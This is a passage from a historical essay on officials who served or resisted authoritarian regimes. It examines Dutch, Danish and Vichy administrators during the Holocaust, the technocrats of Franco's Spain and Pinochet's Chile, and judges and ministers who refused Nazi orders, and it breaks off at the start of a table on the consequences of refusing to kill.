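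Like Speer, Lentz concentrated on the technical problem, but he had much less power and seems to have wanted little besides a perfect system. He did not have to make the identity card so good, and a mediocre one would have been safer for people in hiding. In 1943 he asked to resign, but his request was rejected, according to the title of an EHRI archive file, *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz*.

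Seltzer and Anderson offer some evidence that registration led to deaths. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate in the Netherlands than Dutch Jews did, and they think the best explanation is that more of the refugees had avoided registering. But the refugees also knew the Nazis better, which may have made them quicker to hide. Registration also cannot explain the whole difference in death rates between countries, since the French police had files on Jews too and used them to arrest nearly 13,000 people in Paris in July 1942.

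### Frederiks's letter and his list

Early in 1942 Frederiks asked Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief, what the Germans intended to do with the Jews they were moving to Amsterdam. Rauter told him that Dutch officials would no longer have any say. In March Frederiks drafted a letter to Seyss-Inquart, translated in EHRI's *Concept letter by the Dutch Secretary-general of the Interior to Reichskommissar*. Near the start he wrote, "I will have to obey the order issued", but he went on to argue that the Jews were Dutch citizens and that the laws of war obliged an occupier to respect Dutch law.

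From then on Frederiks could hardly claim that his post allowed him to protect Jews in general. But officials below him kept working on anti-Jewish measures. In 1942 the Social Affairs Ministry sent nearly 8,000 unemployed Jewish men to labour camps inside the Netherlands. In October Rauter emptied the camps and rounded up the men's families, more than 12,000 people altogether. Griffioen and Zeller calculate that this operation accounted for 12 percent of all the Jews the Germans deported from the country.

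Frederiks did save some people. He persuaded Fritz Schmidt, a German commissioner, to exempt five Jews from deportation, and Jan van Dam, the secretary-general for education, then added names of his own. From December 1942 the exempted Jews lived in a castle and a villa near the town of Barneveld. The villa turned out to be in a municipality with a pro-German mayor, so Frederiks moved the municipal boundary.

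About 650 people came under this protection. The Germans had promised to leave them at Barneveld, but sent them to the transit camp at Westerbork in September 1943 and, a year later, to Theresienstadt, a camp-ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia. Almost all survived. Presser interviewed some of them and could not find out why the Germans had never sent them on to a death camp.

Frederiks managed to protect less than half a percent of the Jews in the country. He and Van Dam had mostly chosen people from their own social world, and a Jewish newspaper editor later condemned the list as a form of class selection. Presser suggests that the Germans may have granted the exemptions because doing so gave a man like Frederiks something to do other than resist. The underground newspaper *Het Parool* made a similar charge in October 1943, when it predicted that Frederiks would use the survivors to show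 that he had been right to stay.

Exemptions could also harm the people who received them. The Jewish Council in Amsterdam, which the Germans had set up to pass on their orders, helped distribute temporary deferments of deportation, of which there were as many as 46,000 in December 1942. Many holders stayed at their registered addresses instead of going into hiding, and the police collected them there once the Germans withdrew the deferments. Griffioen and Zeller treat these legal ways of postponing deportation as part of the deportation system.

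### Denmark's bargain

The Danish government surrendered within hours of the German invasion on 9 April 1940. In return, Germany promised to respect the country's independence and left the king, parliament, courts and even the army in place. It dealt with Denmark through the two countries' foreign ministries. This arrangement kept Denmark quiet, and Germany needed few administrators there.

Danish ministers refused to pass anti-Jewish laws, and Denmark had no "Aryan" declaration, yellow star or state register of Jews. In January 1943 Werner Best, the German plenipotentiary, reported to Berlin that the prime minister, Erik Scavenius, would resign with his whole cabinet if Germany raised the subject. Unlike the Dutch protest of November 1940, this was a threat of a specific loss to Germany.

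Under the arrangement, Danish farmers sent Germany large quantities of butter, bacon and beef, and Denmark's central bank advanced much of the money on an account that Germany never settled. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Danish police arrested around 300 communists, more than the Germans had asked for. They included members of parliament, whom the constitution protected, and parliament passed a law two months later to make the arrests legal. In October 1943 the Germans shipped about 150 of these prisoners to the Stutthof concentration camp, where some of them died. During the occupation the Danish authorities also expelled 21 Jewish refugees to Germany, and the Nazis killed most of them.

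The Danish government's cooperation with Germany protected Danish Jews but not communists or stateless foreigners. That protection had value, but a Danish communist could fairly say that the government had sacrificed his safety for other people's.

Strikes and sabotage ended the bargain in the summer of 1943. The Germans demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The cabinet refused, and on 29 August it ceased to govern. The heads of the ministries, led by Nils Svenningsen of the Foreign Ministry, then ran the country without ministers, much as the Dutch secretaries-general did.

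Ten days later, Best proposed deporting Denmark's Jews. At the end of September a German shipping expert on his staff, Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, warned Danish politicians, who told the Jewish community. On 1 October, hours before the raid, the department heads discussed offering to intern the Jews in Danish camps, hoping to keep them in the country. Svenningsen put the idea to Best, who went ahead with the raid.

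The proposal shows how far decent officials could go to prevent something worse. If Best had accepted it, the Danish police would have searched for people whom other Danes were helping to hide, and put them where the Germans could find them.

Best's men had orders not to break down doors, and the raid caught only a few hundred people. Sweden had publicly offered asylum, and over the next three weeks more than 7,000 Jews got there, most of them in fishing boats. Doctors, fishermen, clergy and resistance groups organised the crossings. The Germans sent about 470 people to Theresienstadt. The officials did help these prisoners, by sending parcels and repeatedly asking the Germans about them, and most of the prisoners came home.

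### The shield of Vichy

In his farewell message of August 1944, Marshal Philippe Pétain told the French that, since he could not be their sword, he had tried to be their shield. The historian Robert Aron gave this claim a respectable form in his *Histoire de Vichy* (1954), arguing that Pétain had played for time and spared France the worst of German rule while Charles de Gaulle fought on from abroad. Aron relied heavily on the testimony of former Vichy officials and the records of their trials.

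The American historian Robert Paxton largely refuted the claim that Vichy had shielded the French from worse German treatment in *Vichy France* (1972). Using captured German documents, he found that Vichy often made offers before the Germans made demands. Pétain and his ministers wanted a place for France in Hitler's Europe and a chance to remake French society. Paxton also compared France with occupied countries that had no government of their own, and found that the French were not clearly better off in food, money or forced labour.

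The persecution of the Jews fits Paxton's account. Vichy issued its first general anti-Jewish law in October 1940 on its own initiative, and in August 1941 the Paris police arrested more than 4,000 Jews. In July 1942 René Bousquet, the head of the French police, agreed to help deport foreign and stateless Jews in return for more autonomy for his force. Germany had about 7,400 policemen in France, compared with about 100,000 French policemen. In August the French authorities handed over more than 10,000 Jews from the unoccupied zone, whom the Germans could not have reached without French help.

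Vichy's defenders can point to two interruptions in the deportations. After bishops protested and the United States applied pressure, the prime minister, Pierre Laval, stopped the mass arrests in September 1942, and thirty trains that Adolf Eichmann had reserved for October never ran. In August 1943 Pétain refused to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship, a step the Germans had required before deporting them in large numbers. Griffioen and Zeller credit the government with both interruptions.

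About 24,500 of the 80,000 dead were French citizens. If citizens and foreigners each made up about half of the Jews in France, as Griffioen and Zeller's description suggests, about 15 percent of the citizens and 35 percent of the foreigners died. Vichy's distinction between them therefore saved some lives. But the same refusals also count against Laval and Pétain, because a government that could halt the arrests in September could very probably have limited them in July.

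### How much the officials explain

Only 1.5 percent of Denmark's Jews died, compared with 74 percent in the Netherlands. Comparing the Netherlands with Belgium helps in judging how far officials deserve credit or blame for this gap, because in both countries ministers had fled and secretaries-general had stayed. Jews in Belgium fared much better than those in the Netherlands, even though more than 90 percent of them were immigrants or refugees, who might have been expected to fare worse than the settled Dutch community.

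Griffioen and Zeller counted who made the arrests. Dutch regular police were wholly or mainly responsible for seizing about 26,000 Jews, or 19 percent of those in the country. Belgian police helped to seize about 4,300, or 7 percent. This difference of 12 percentage points accounts for about a third of the 35-point gap between the death rates they use, 75 percent for the Netherlands and 40 percent for Belgium. Bakker's claim that Dutch policemen carried out most of the deportations is hard to reconcile with this count.

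A third is a rough figure. It is too high if German police would have caught some of the same people anyway, and too low because it leaves out the clerks who registered them and the labour officials who sent them to camps. The secretaries-general were also not solely to blame for the police, since Rauter had taken control of the force from them. The comparison with France is another reason for caution. At least 61 percent of those who died there had passed through the hands of the French police or died in French camps. That is about 15 percent of all the Jews in France, not far below the Dutch figure, yet the overall death rate in France was only a third of the Dutch rate.

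Several other things separated the Netherlands from Denmark:

- **Type of occupation.** Germany offered Denmark mild terms at the outset, before any Danish official had bargained for them. The Dutch had fought, their government was still at war from London, and committed Nazis ran the occupation.
- **Timing.** Deportations from the Netherlands began in July 1942, when few hiding places existed. The last big round-up in Amsterdam took place on 29 September 1943, two days before the raid in Denmark. By then Germany was losing the war and the Danish resistance was growing.
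- **Numbers.** The Netherlands had about eighteen times as many Jews. At the pace of the Danish crossings, it would have taken more than a year to ferry them all to safety.
- **Distance.** Sweden lies only a few kilometres from Denmark across the narrowest part of the strait. The nearest neutral refuge for Dutch Jews was Switzerland, beyond Belgium and France.
- **Registration.** Denmark had no equivalent of Lentz's system. However, German police stole the Jewish community's own records shortly before the raid, so they did have addresses.

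Norway helps to show that a small Jewish community and a neutral neighbour were not enough by themselves to protect Jews. It had only about 2,000 Jews and a long border with Sweden, and its Supreme Court judges had resigned in December 1940 rather than accept German interference. Even so, more than a third of its Jews died. The Norwegian police arrested many of them in the autumn of 1942, when there was less warning and less organised help than in Denmark a year later.

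That makes timing look especially important, and the Danish government deserves part of the credit for it. By refusing anti-Jewish laws for more than three years, it kept the subject off the agenda until escape had become possible. The raid came within five weeks of the government's fall. But Danish ministers could refuse because Germany valued the cooperation of an elected government, and the Dutch secretaries-general had no such government whose cooperation they could withdraw.

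The Dutch officials could not have produced the Danish result, but they might have saved thousands of people by refusing to circulate the declaration, leaving the register to the Germans or keeping the labour exchanges out of the camps. The Germans would probably have replaced some of them with Dutch Nazis, as they did anyway. Most of the original secretaries-general had resigned or been dismissed by early 1942, mainly over other matters, and many therefore left office without having used their posts to protect the Jews.

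### After the liberation

The Dutch purge opened about 30,000 files on public servants, but Bakker finds that it did not treat cooperation with anti-Jewish measures as an offence, except by policemen who had robbed or beaten the people they hunted. Frederiks lost his post because he had weakened resistance to the Germans. His discharge was honourable because the investigators thought him loyal and believed he had prevented much suffering by staying, though they did not take the suffering of the Jews into account.

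Hirschfeld, who had helped to remove Jews from business life, left with the cabinet's generous thanks and went on to administer Marshall Plan aid. Bakker adds that Lentz went to prison for three years, but the sentence was for his work on labour conscription and a ration card that made life difficult for the resistance. The official who had run the Social Affairs Ministry lost his job for helping to send Dutch workers to Germany, but kept 70 percent of his pension rights. Nobody asked him about the Jewish labour camps. In January 2020 Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised for what the authorities had done.

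In Denmark, a parliamentary commission examined the wartime ministers and recommended no impeachments. Vilhelm Buhl, who as prime minister had urged Danes to report saboteurs to the police, led the first government after the liberation, and Svenningsen later returned to the top of the Foreign Ministry. Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen condemned the policy of cooperation in 2003 and apologised for the expulsion of the refugees in 2005. Most historians have judged the policy less harshly than he did because of the lives it spared.

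French courts dealt first with treason, condemning Pétain and Laval to death in 1945. Laval was shot, but de Gaulle commuted Pétain's sentence. In 1949 a court sentenced Bousquet to five years' loss of civic rights, but lifted the penalty at once because he was said to have helped the Resistance. Prosecutors eventually charged him with crimes against humanity, but a gunman killed him in 1993 before his trial.

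Maurice Papon, who later stood trial, became secretary-general of the prefecture at Bordeaux in June 1942. His responsibilities included the office for Jewish affairs. The authorities sent about 1,600 Jews from the region to Drancy, the transit camp outside Paris, and most were then deported to Auschwitz. After the war Papon became head of the Paris police and then budget minister, a post he held until 1981, when a newspaper published wartime documents he had signed.

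Papon said that he had only passed on his superiors' orders, had taken names off the lists and had stayed to help the Resistance. In 1981, a panel of former resisters that he had asked to judge his record accepted that he had helped the Resistance, but concluded that he should have resigned in July 1942, when the deportations began.

On 2 April 1998 a jury in Bordeaux convicted Papon of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in arresting and detaining Jews, and he received ten years in prison. It acquitted him of complicity in their murder. French juries did not then give reasons, but the verdict suggests that the jurors doubted whether he had known that the deported Jews would be killed. Weizsäcker's judges had not required such exact knowledge.

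The court ordered Papon to pay damages to the victims' families. In 2002 France's highest administrative court ruled that the state had to pay half. It reasoned that the French administration had set up the internment camp, the office for Jewish affairs and the police operations that made the deportations easier, and that the Germans had not forced it to do so.

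## Economists who said growth would bring freedom: Franco's Spain and Pinochet's Chile

Officials in occupied Europe could hope that Germany would lose the war. Francisco Franco and Augusto Pinochet faced no such enemy, but some of the experts who served them, and many who defended those experts, said prosperity would eventually end the dictatorships. On this view, an expert does not have to soften a decree or save a prisoner, because he is changing the country the dictator governs.

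For this to be true, four things have to happen:

1. The experts' reforms produce lasting growth.
2. Growth creates a large middle class with education and property.
3. These people want a say in government, and the regime gives way.
4. Freedom arrives sooner than it would have if the experts had refused to serve.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a growing economy also gives a dictator money, foreign support and contented subjects. An economist who succeeds can therefore strengthen a dictatorship, as Schacht did in his early work for Hitler.

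### The Spanish ministers of 1957

Franco had ruled Spain since winning the civil war in 1939. His policy of self-sufficiency had left the country poor, and by the late 1950s it was running out of foreign currency. In February 1957 he made Mariano Navarro Rubio finance minister and Alberto Ullastres commerce minister. Laureano López Rodó, a professor of administrative law, was already working for Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, Franco's closest aide. All three men belonged to Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation that encourages its members to seek holiness in their ordinary work.

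Their political rivals called them technocrats, according to the prologue to Hofmann's *Una modernidad autoritaria*. The rivals, mostly from the Falange, Spain's fascist party, suspected a religious conspiracy. Casanova (1983), in *The Opus Dei Ethic, the Technocrats and the Modernization of Spain*, concludes that the number of Opus Dei members among the technocrats was largely a coincidence. The historian Paul Preston thinks their arrival was neither sinister nor astute. Opus Dei quotes him in a selection of scholars' comments and had an interest in choosing that one, but Preston is not sympathetic to the regime.

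Franco distrusted their plans. Navarro Rubio said he won Franco over by asking what they would do if they had to bring back ration cards and then frost killed the orange crop, one of Spain's main exports. Ullastres presented the Stabilization Plan to the Cortes, Franco's parliament, on 20 July 1959, according to course notes from UC3M, a university in Madrid. The government cut spending and credit to bring down inflation, and devalued the peseta from 42 to 60 to the dollar. This made Spanish goods and holidays cheaper for foreigners, whose money paid for the machinery that Spanish factories needed. The government also let in more imports and foreign investment.

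The first result was a recession. Many workers left for France, Germany and Switzerland, and the wages they sent home became another source of foreign currency. Then, from 1960 to 1973, the economy grew by about 7 percent a year, one of the fastest rates in the world. The annual number of foreign visitors rose from about 6 million to more than 30 million, and the share of Spaniards who worked in farming fell from about two fifths to about a quarter. Spain did acquire a large urban middle class.

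It is less clear how much credit the ministers deserve for this. Opus Dei also quotes the economist Manuel Jesús González, who wrote that international organisations and the United States had pushed Spain into the change of 1957–59. Western Europe was booming too, and would almost certainly have sent tourists south anyway. López Rodó's own contribution was three development plans that ran from 1964 to 1975, when growth was already rapid. They followed the French model, setting binding targets for the public sector and offering private firms tax relief and cheap credit to invest in chosen regions.

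### Better administration and the same police

López Rodó wanted to manage the state as if it were the country's largest company. He helped write laws in 1957 and 1958 that gave ministries common procedures and citizens clearer ways to challenge official decisions. The 1958 procedure law survived into the 1990s, well after Spain had become a democracy, which is good evidence that it was useful. It helped citizens in disputes with an office over a licence or a pension, but it did not help members of banned parties.

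In April 1963 the regime shot Julián Grimau, a Communist leader, for acts it said he had committed in the civil war. Navarro Rubio and Ullastres sat in the cabinet that let the execution go ahead. That December the government created a Public Order Court, which tried people for illegal meetings, propaganda and membership of banned groups. López Rodó, who sat in the cabinet from 1965 to January 1974, was a member when the government declared a state of emergency throughout Spain in 1969. The regime shot five more men on 27 September 1975, less than two months before Franco died.

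Many of the people the police arrested in these years were students and industrial workers, groups that had grown with the economy. Growth produced demands for political change, as the theory predicted, but Franco's government responded mostly with repression.

López Rodó and Carrero Blanco persuaded Franco to name Prince Juan Carlos as his heir in July 1969, and this is López Rodó's strongest claim to have prepared Spain for democracy. Juan Carlos became king in November 1975 and appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister in July 1976. Spain held free elections in June 1977.

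Yet Juan Carlos had sworn in 1969 to uphold the principles of Franco's movement, and his sponsors expected him to keep that oath. Carrero Blanco, who was meant to hold the system together after Franco, became prime minister in June 1973. Basque separatists killed him six months later, and López Rodó was left out of the next cabinet. The men who planned the succession were no longer in power when Juan Carlos became king and used his position to dismantle the regime.

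The technocrats' aims are still disputed. López Rodó is often credited with predicting that Spain would be ready for democracy once income per head reached $1,000, or $2,000 in some versions. *Technicians of the Spirit*, a doctoral dissertation on the ideas behind Spanish technocracy, argues that its thinkers wanted a consumer society protected from parliamentary politics. *Los caminos de la apertura política (1962-1969)* (2009) asks whether the reform proposals of the 1960s were meant to allow more opinions or to win a struggle for control of the regime. López Rodó's prediction is consistent with either purpose, because it could also justify delaying democracy.

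The technocrats may have helped bring about democracy even if they did not intend to. Spain had far more to lose from a civil war in 1975 than in 1936, and its businessmen wanted to join the European Economic Community, which would not admit a dictatorship. But the technocrats also rescued a government that was nearly bankrupt in 1959, and it lasted another sixteen years. Nobody can know whether Franco would have fallen without them. His regime had survived hunger and diplomatic isolation in the 1940s, so it might have survived bankruptcy too. But Portugal was poorer than Spain, and its dictatorship fell in April 1974, while Franco was still in power.

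### The Chicago economists and "the Brick"

In the mid-1950s the Catholic University in Santiago agreed to send students to the University of Chicago in a programme paid for with American aid. Their teachers included Milton Friedman and Arnold Harberger, who says in Docuseek's 2015 documentary *Chicago Boys* that Chicago trained 25 or 30 of them. They came home convinced that Chile needed free markets, but for more than ten years almost no politician agreed. In 1970 they offered their ideas to Jorge Alessandri, the conservative candidate for president, but his advisers thought the ideas were too radical. The socialist Salvador Allende won the election.

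In late 1972, with the economy in serious trouble, a retired naval captain named Roberto Kelly arranged for a group of these economists to write a recovery plan. According to Reason's *Chile's Economic Revolution*, they presented it as an academic exercise but clearly meant someone to use it. The Nation's *The United States Didn’t Just Help Topple Allende* reports that the armed forces were reluctant to move against Allende until they had an economic plan. Reason is sympathetic to free markets and The Nation is very hostile to the economists, so their agreement that the plan had a practical purpose is some evidence that it did. Like Schacht, these men helped prepare the way for the dictatorship they served.

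Readers called the economic plan "the Brick" because its typescript was so heavy. It ran to 189 pages and proposed lower tariffs, a value-added tax and widespread privatisation, including of social security, according to Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship*. Pinochet and the other commanders overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Three days later they asked Sergio de Castro, one of the plan's main writers, to advise the officer in charge of the economy. *Le leader des Chicago Boys* (Larrouqué, 2026) describes how de Castro began by attacking price controls on some 3,500 goods and services.

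At first the officers preferred gradual change. Inflation was still 369 percent at the end of 1974, and in March 1975 Friedman met Pinochet in Santiago for 45 minutes. The government was printing money to cover its deficit, and Friedman recommended a "shock treatment" of cutting spending by 20 or 25 percent and ending the printing. On 24 April the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced a plan along these lines. Edwards and Montes (2022), in *Milton Friedman in Chile*, find that officials had been designing it before Friedman arrived. Sebastian Edwards had worked for the bank whose foundation invited Friedman, but he discloses this, and the dates make it believable that the Chileans could have devised the plan without Friedman.

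The economy then went through two depressions and two booms:

| Year | Economy | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Output falls by nearly 15%; inflation is 341% | Shock plan; de Castro becomes economy minister |
| 1977 | Output grows by almost 10%; inflation falls to 84% | De Castro is finance minister |
| 1982 | Output falls by 14%; unemployment passes 25% | De Castro resigns |
| 1988 | Output grows by 7.3%; unemployment is 9.9% | Pinochet loses a plebiscite |
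| 1989 | Output grows by 10.5%; unemployment is 7.9% | His former finance minister loses the presidential election |

The crash of 1982 grew out of the fight against inflation. In June 1979 the government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar, expecting Chilean inflation to fall quickly to the international rate. Inflation fell too slowly, so Chilean goods became increasingly expensive for foreigners while imports became cheap. By 1981 the deficit on trade and other foreign payments had reached 8 percent of national output and was being covered by foreign bank loans. De Castro refused to devalue and left office in April 1982. When the government devalued in June, companies that had borrowed in dollars owed far more in pesos. Many of them went bankrupt, and so did the banks that had lent to them.

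Steady growth came only after 1984. Hernán Büchi, finance minister from 1985, kept the peso cheap to help exporters and continued to privatise. Edwards and Montes quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who credits this recovery to combining markets with regulation, not to the free market. Pinochet's economists can reply that exports grew so fast because they had cut tariffs and opened the country in the 1970s. Both accounts fit the figures. But the reforms took ten years and two depressions to produce lasting growth, so they are a weak argument for serving a dictator in the meantime.

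Most of the benefit to poorer Chileans also came later. By the World Bank's measure, 24 percent of Chileans were poor in 1989, Pinochet's last full year in power, and 5 percent in 2016.

### The vote of 1988

Pinochet's 1980 constitution gave him eight more years in power from 1981, after which voters would accept or reject a single candidate chosen by the military commanders. The government held a referendum on the constitution without an electoral register and announced that 67 percent had approved it. When the eight years were nearly over, the commanders chose Pinochet as the candidate. On 5 October 1988 about 55 percent voted "No", and in March 1990 he handed over the presidency to Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat.

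It is hard to believe that good economic management got Chileans their freedom early, though the economists' defenders can say that the vote was the opening they had promised. The military governments of Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil had worse economic records by the mid-1980s and gave up power sooner, between 1983 and 1985, although Argentina had also lost a war. In Chile, opposition revived during the depression, when large protests began in 1983, and not during the good years. Pinochet agreed to the vote because he expected to win it, and the boom was his main argument for a "Yes". The commanders of the other services then accepted the result, which he might otherwise have tried to evade.

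### Letelier's charge

Orlando Letelier had served Allende as ambassador in Washington and as a minister. In August 1976 he attacked the economists in *The 'Chicago Boys' in Chile*, an article in The Nation. Three weeks later, agents of Pinochet's secret police killed him and a colleague, Ronni Moffitt, with a bomb in his car in Washington.

Letelier was answering people who praised Chile's economic policy and deplored the government's torture as though the two were unrelated. He called repression and economic freedom for a few "two sides of the same coin". He argued that the policy moved wealth from workers to owners. By his figures, employees' share of national income fell from 62.9 percent in 1972 to 38.2 percent in 1974. He wrote that most Chileans would never have voted for this, and that Allende's coalition had gained support in the March 1973 congressional elections. In his view, the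 government therefore had to enforce the policy by killing thousands of people, jailing more than 100,000 and closing the unions.

He overstated popular support for Allende, whose coalition won only about 44 percent of the vote in March 1973. The timing also weakens the strongest version of his argument. The regime committed more than half of its killings before the end of 1973, well over a year before the shock plan, and it would have hunted down the left whatever its economic policy. But a policy can depend on repression without causing it. When Cauas cut spending in 1975, the military had already outlawed the main union federation, banned the parties of the left and censored the press, so people who lost their jobs could do little to resist.

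Some people who disagreed with Letelier about much else accepted this part of his case. *Toward a Free Market Economy* quotes Eduardo Frei, the Christian Democrat who had governed before Allende, as saying in 1979 that nobody could impose an economy at such a social cost without a dictatorship. Rolf Lüders, a Chicago economist who became finance minister after the crash, said in the 2015 documentary that an authoritarian state had been "necessary to make the change that was made".

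Bolivia is a partial counterexample. Its elected government ended a far worse inflation in 1985 with a similar shock program, although it declared a state of siege and sent union leaders into internal exile. In Chile, Aylwin's government kept most of the market reforms and extended some of them. This shows that voters would tolerate the system once it was producing growth, but they might still have rejected the depression of 1975.

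### Friedman's answers

Two months before Letelier's essay, Friedman had defended himself by comparing an economist to a doctor who helps a government end a plague. Letelier quoted the comparison to reject it. The comparison fits advice that helps everyone, but Friedman had told Chileans that the cure would mean high unemployment for a time, and the people who would be out of work had no way to refuse it.

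Friedman pointed out that nobody had protested when he lectured in the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and he later said the same of his visit to communist China, as Econlib's *Henderson on The Chile Project* recounts. His critics can fairly be called inconsistent, but that doesn't settle whether any of the visits was right. He also wrote in 1975 that a military junta was more likely than a communist state to give way to democracy, and that in Chile this depended on economic success. Lüders recalled forty years later that Friedman had told Pinochet in person that economic freedom would lead to political freedom.

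In August 1976 Friedman wrote to Pinochet on behalf of Fernando Flores, a former minister under Allende who had spent almost three years in prison camps. The military released Flores at about that time, though there is no proof that the letter was the reason. On a second visit, in 1981, Friedman told a conference that a parliamentary democracy could carry out the same reforms. Soon afterwards he predicted in Newsweek that the free-market policy would not last unless civilians replaced the soldiers. Pinochet wavered after the crash but kept the policy for the rest of his rule, so it lasted longer under the dictatorship than Friedman had expected.

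These answers are a weaker defense of the economists who held office. Friedman spent six days in Chile on each visit, while de Castro served the regime for almost nine years.

### What the economists knew

De Castro said in the documentary that he had known nothing about the killings and torture and "didn't know anyone who had been killed" by the government. Yet according to The Nation, officials of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US State Department kept complaining about the repression. When the director, Carola Fuentes, asked whether he had ever raised these complaints with Pinochet, he said no. He said he felt pain for the tortured and the torturers, and that he would still have served even knowing what he now knew. Official commissions have recognised more than 3,000 people whom the regime killed or made disappear, and tens of thousands whom it imprisoned or tortured.

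De Castro had at least some room to oppose Pinochet, and he was not too frightened to use it. Larrouqué reports that he resisted Pinochet for several weeks in 1982 over the value of the peso. Like Schacht in 1939, he took his stand on the currency. After leaving the government, he ran a pension fund, in an industry that the privatisation of social security had created, and then a bank.

Harberger says in the film that human rights violations were not necessary for "the good things that we have". If he is right, ministers could have objected to torture without endangering their reforms, and de Castro's silence becomes harder to defend. Lüders's view, that only an authoritarian state could have made the change, explains the silence better, but accepting it means accepting much of what Letelier said.

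### Growth and the survival of dictators

Political scientists have looked beyond Spain and Chile for a general pattern. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in the 1990s that wealth helps democracies survive but does not bring down dictatorships. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, disagreed and found that richer dictatorships are also more likely to become democracies. They opened with Chile, where income per person was $3,400 in 1985, and Benin, where it was about a third as much. Both countries became democracies within about a year of each other, which shows that income predicts little in a single case.

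Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, offers a way to reconcile the two positions. He finds that higher income makes democracy more likely, but mostly over 10 to 20 years and only after the dictator has left office. In the short run, faster growth improves the ruler's chances of staying in power. In a later review, Treisman adds that economic crises and military defeats can also trigger the effect of income on democracy.

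Spain fits this well. In Good Authority, Treisman compares the country's income with a standard democracy score and finds that the score hardly moved while Franco lived, even as Spain grew richer. Chile fits less well, because Pinochet lost power in the middle of a boom, though in a vote whose date he had accepted eight years earlier.

This makes the case for an economist to serve much weaker than the slogan about growth and freedom suggests. If Treisman is right, growth first helps the dictator stay in power, and may bring the public freedom after he has died or fallen. An economist who serves a 45-year-old dictator could be helping to keep him in power for decades.

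The experts' own contribution is harder to measure. *Ministries matter*, a study of technocrats in authoritarian governments, reports that ministers without a party make up about 30 percent of all ministers in autocracies, a larger share than in democracies. Scholars of these regimes generally expect competent ministers to make a regime perform better and last longer. But dictators often appoint such ministers when the regime is already in trouble, as Franco did in 1957 and Pinochet in 1975. Simply comparing how long regimes last with and without technocrats could therefore understate how useful technocrats are to dictators.

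## What refusal and resignation cost, and what they achieved

Officials who said they had stayed to prevent worse usually compared themselves with a crueller official who might have replaced them. They seldom mentioned colleagues who had refused an order or resigned, although those cases show what happened to officials who said no and whether it did any good.

### A judge and the asylum killings

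Lothar Kreyssig was a judge in Brandenburg, near Berlin, where his court was responsible for mentally ill people under legal guardianship. *Ein unbequemer Amtsrichter im Dritten Reich* (Gruchmann, 1984) published extracts from his personnel file, which show that he had annoyed the Party for years. In May 1933 he walked out of a ceremony before his colleagues unveiled a portrait of Hitler. He never joined the Party, and he helped lead the Confessing Church, a Protestant movement that opposed Nazi control of their church. In 1935 the Gauleiter of Saxony demanded his dismissal. The Justice Ministry declined, and two years later it found him a post close to a farm he had bought.

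In 1940 Kreyssig learned that patients from a local asylum were disappearing to a killing centre. On 8 July he wrote to his superiors that the state had removed whole areas of life from the law, first the concentration camps and now the asylums. He then forbade several asylums to move any ward of his court without his consent. He also reported Philipp Bouhler, the Party leader responsible for the killings, to the prosecutor for murder, but heard nothing more.

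Gürtner, the justice minister, summoned Kreyssig on 13 November and showed him a copy of Hitler's written authorisation for the killings. He suggested that Kreyssig withdraw his ban by saying he now realised that the law did not require a judge's consent to transfers. Kreyssig would not accept that the killings were lawful. Gürtner told him that nobody who did not recognise the Führer's will as a source of law could remain a judge, and a few days later Kreyssig asked to retire.

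Kreyssig stopped work that December and retired formally in July 1942 on a full pension. Schlegelberger, by then acting minister, sent the request for Kreyssig's retirement to Hitler's chancellery and dropped the disciplinary case against him. The Gestapo asked what the ministry was doing about Kreyssig but never arrested him, which he later called "a pure miracle".

Kreyssig had advantages that many judges lacked. Gruchmann notes that his farm made him less dependent on his salary, and that his superiors considered him an excellent lawyer and an honourable patriot. One of them also did not want to give the Confessing Church a martyr. A socialist judge with no land could not have counted on the same treatment.

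He lost his career, but he does not seem to have stopped the killings even locally. T4-Denkmal's *Jurists* describes his efforts as "all to no avail". It also mentions Ferdinand Eypeltauer, the chief prosecutor in Linz, who began investigating a death at the Hartheim killing centre but stopped in 1941 under orders.

Judges who opposed the killing of patients had the law on their side. An article in *JUSTICE* (2026) explains that it was still a crime in Germany and that prosecutors had a duty to investigate crimes they knew about. The regime relied on secrecy and on judges who would go along with the killings. The ministry could quietly retire one judge, but it would have had much more trouble if fifty had issued the same ban. In April 1941 Schlegelberger held a conference to reassure senior jurists, which suggests that the ministry was worried about this.

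### A minister and the Party badge

On 30 January 1937 Hitler enrolled in the Party those cabinet ministers who did not yet belong to it, and gave them its gold badge. Schacht and Gürtner accepted. Paul von Eltz-Rübenach, a Catholic engineer who was minister of both transport and posts, refused, and according to the Nuremberg prosecutors he was the only minister to do so. In his letter to Hitler, read out at the trial and reproduced by PHDN (1945), he said that his conscience forbade him to join while Party officers were attacking the Christian churches. He asked to resign, and Hitler let him go.

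von Mettenheim (2023), in *Paul Freiherr von Eltz-Rübenach*, calls the refusal his "strong hour". The biographer is married to Eltz's granddaughter, but he also includes a chapter on racial discrimination as daily business in the two ministries. In June 1934 the SS had murdered Erich Klausener, a prominent Catholic and one of Eltz's own officials, in his office at the ministry. Eltz stayed for another two and a half years. Even in his letter of resignation he told Hitler that he had never done his duty "with greater joy and satisfaction".

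Eltz lost his two ministries and retired to the Rhineland. A newspaper report digitised by the Badische Landesbibliothek shows that by 4 February he had greeted Julius Dorpmüller, his successor at the Transport Ministry. Wilhelm Ohnesorge took over the Postal Ministry. In London, The Spectator's *The "Kultur Kampf"* (1937) connected Eltz's departure with the conflict over Catholic schools, so it attracted some attention abroad. But the Party's campaign against the churches continued.

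Dorpmüller's railways later carried Jews to the death camps. Little in Eltz's record suggests that he would have stopped the trains if he had stayed, and Dorpmüller had already been running the railways under him.

### Refusing to kill

An order to shoot people is a harder test than a badge. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, collected 85 cases in which Germans refused to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners of war. He found them in the records of West Germany's central office for investigating Nazi crimes, at Ludwigsburg, and checked what had happened to each person. Some cases appear in more than one row:

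| Consequence of refusing | Cases |
|---|---|
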